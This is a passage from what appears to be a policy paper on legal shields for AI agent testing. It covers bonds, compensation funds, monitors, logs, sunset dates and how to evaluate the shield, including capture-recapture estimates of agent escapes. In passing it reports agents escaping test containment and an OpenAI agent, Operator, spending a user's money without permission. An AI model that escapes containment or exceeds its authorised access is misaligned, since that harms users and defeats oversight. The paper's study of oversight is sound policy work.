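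A bond is money, set aside by the developer or promised by a guarantor, that an official can pay out after an accident. It raises T even when nobody can sue. If a guarantor pays, it can normally recover the money from the developer, so the developer still has a reason to prevent accidents unless it goes bankrupt. The weakness of a bond is that its amount is fixed, so a $20 million bond gives no more reason to prevent a $2 billion accident than a $20 million one, and it burdens a start-up far more than a company worth a trillion dollars.

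A **no-fault fund** can pay victims whether or not the developer was careless, which would suit small losses. Haykel recounts that in February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Nobody would bring a negligence suit over that amount, but a simple claim to the fund might work.

The fund affects care only through the developer's contributions, and payments into the vaccine and nuclear schemes hardly vary with a company's own record. Charging more after an accident would help, but a careless developer could go years without a serious one. The fund could instead charge by the number of agents in each test. That would discourage unnecessary testing but would not reward better isolation or monitoring, because two tests of the same size would incur the same charge whatever their safeguards.

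**State-backed compensation.** Tran's proposed state-backed fund would help victims who can't show how an opaque AI system caused their loss, but it would not change T. Tran also observes that fines discourage dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt, and that firms may go "sandbox shopping" for the country with the loosest rules. A government that paid victims while waiving fines would remove the pressure that both compensation claims and fines put on the developer.

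A government that compensates victims could restore some of the pressure on developers to be careful by reserving the right to recover its payments from a careless developer. Having to pay would also give the government a reason to inspect tests. But compensation reduces the number of angry victims, so legislators may feel less need to end the shield.

Outside monitors can keep the risk at today's level if they make developers spend as much on precautions as they do under present law. To do that, the monitors need the power to stop a test.

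Monitors can also miss problems they would rather not find. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear oversight before the Fukushima disaster, where people followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. A monitor who depends on the developer for pay or for permission to return has a similar reason to ignore problems.

The NTSB offers a better model for investigating accidents. It is independent, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A company can therefore cooperate without having the report used against it in those lawsuits, and victims can still sue using other evidence. An AI investigator with the same protection would provide some of the openness that sponsors expect from immunity, and would reduce developers' care much less than immunity would.

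Preserving complete logs does little under complete immunity, because nobody can use them to bring a claim. It matters much more if private suits are still allowed. Suppose the law waives only fines, and better logs raise the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay from 30 to 60 per cent. T is then 90, and the risk falls to 2.2 per cent, below the 2.9 per cent under present law. With better logs, this developer could therefore be more careful than it is today, even without the threat of fines.

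The recordings from Uber's car also show the limits of logs. Investigators used them to establish where the operator was looking in the final seconds, but found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her earlier trips. Reviewing AI logs is harder, because a test with tens of thousands of agents produces far more text than a person can read. The developer also decides what its systems record, unless the law specifies it.

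A fixed end date encourages developers to maintain precautions that will outlast the shield, if they believe the date will hold. But developers may expect the shield to be renewed, and they may rush their riskiest tests into the protected period. A legislature can make the date more believable by requiring an independent evaluation before any vote to renew. It has to arrange the evaluation before the shield starts, because some of the necessary information can't be collected later.

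The effects of these conditions can overlap. In the example, a developer that would forfeit a $20 million bond after an accident spends $1.8 million on precautions. If monitors already require it to spend $2.5 million, the bond doesn't reduce the risk further. The bond would still pay victims, and it might encourage precautions that monitors can't see.

### Checking the forecast afterwards

An evaluation should begin with a baseline of how developers behaved before the shield. The baseline should cover at least a year and end before the legislature announces the start date, since developers who expect protection may postpone dangerous tests until then. For each developer, it should include the number and scale of tests, the precautions taken, the number of agents that escaped and how long the developer took to notice.

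Driverless cars show why the number of tests matters. American companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. The definition of a reportable crash matters too. Of 736 reported crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, the researchers judged only 22 per cent serious enough that a person would typically have told the police. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Anyone who compared raw totals from before and after that change would have mistaken the narrower definition for safer driving. An AI evaluation should keep the same definition of an escape throughout.

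Comparing shielded developers with firms that test similar systems without the shield helps separate its effect from other changes, such as better models or new security tools. But if developers volunteer for the shield, the volunteers may be unusually careful, or unusually worried about what their tests will do. Shared incident reports could also make the unshielded firms safer, which would hide part of the shield's benefit.

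Staggered entry solves the problem that volunteers may differ from developers who don't apply, because it compares volunteers with each other. If ten developers apply, a lottery could admit five this year and five next year, with the later group serving as the comparison until it joins. Because chance decides the order, the groups should be alike on average, although with only five companies in each they could still differ a good deal. Developers in the later group might also save their riskiest tests for the year they are protected. They would then look safer than usual in the first year, and the shield would look worse than it is. Counting risky tests in both years would reveal whether developers had postponed them.

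Accident counts alone will rarely be enough to show whether the shield makes testing riskier. If it raised the risk of an accident from 2.9 to 6.7 per cent, an evaluator would need roughly 500 series of tests with the shield and another 500 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. A smaller increase would require many more. Evaluators should therefore also measure precautions directly, such as the share of runs that somebody watched and the share in which agents could reach the internet. A decline in these precautions would be detectable long before a rise in accidents.

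A rise in incident reports can mean more candour or more accidents. Evaluators can separate the two if outsiders, such as website owners and security researchers, keep their own list of escapes. Suppose that before the shield a developer reports 12 escapes, outsiders find 10, and three appear on both lists. The developer reported 30% of the escapes that outsiders found, so if it reported the same share of all escapes, there were about 40. A year later it reports 30, outsiders again find 10, and six appear on both lists. The same calculation now gives a total of about 50.

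Reports have risen by 150 per cent but escapes by only 25 per cent, so most of the increase in reports comes from greater candour. The estimate of escapes is probably a little low in both years, because a large escape is both easier for outsiders to notice and harder for a developer to leave out of its reports.
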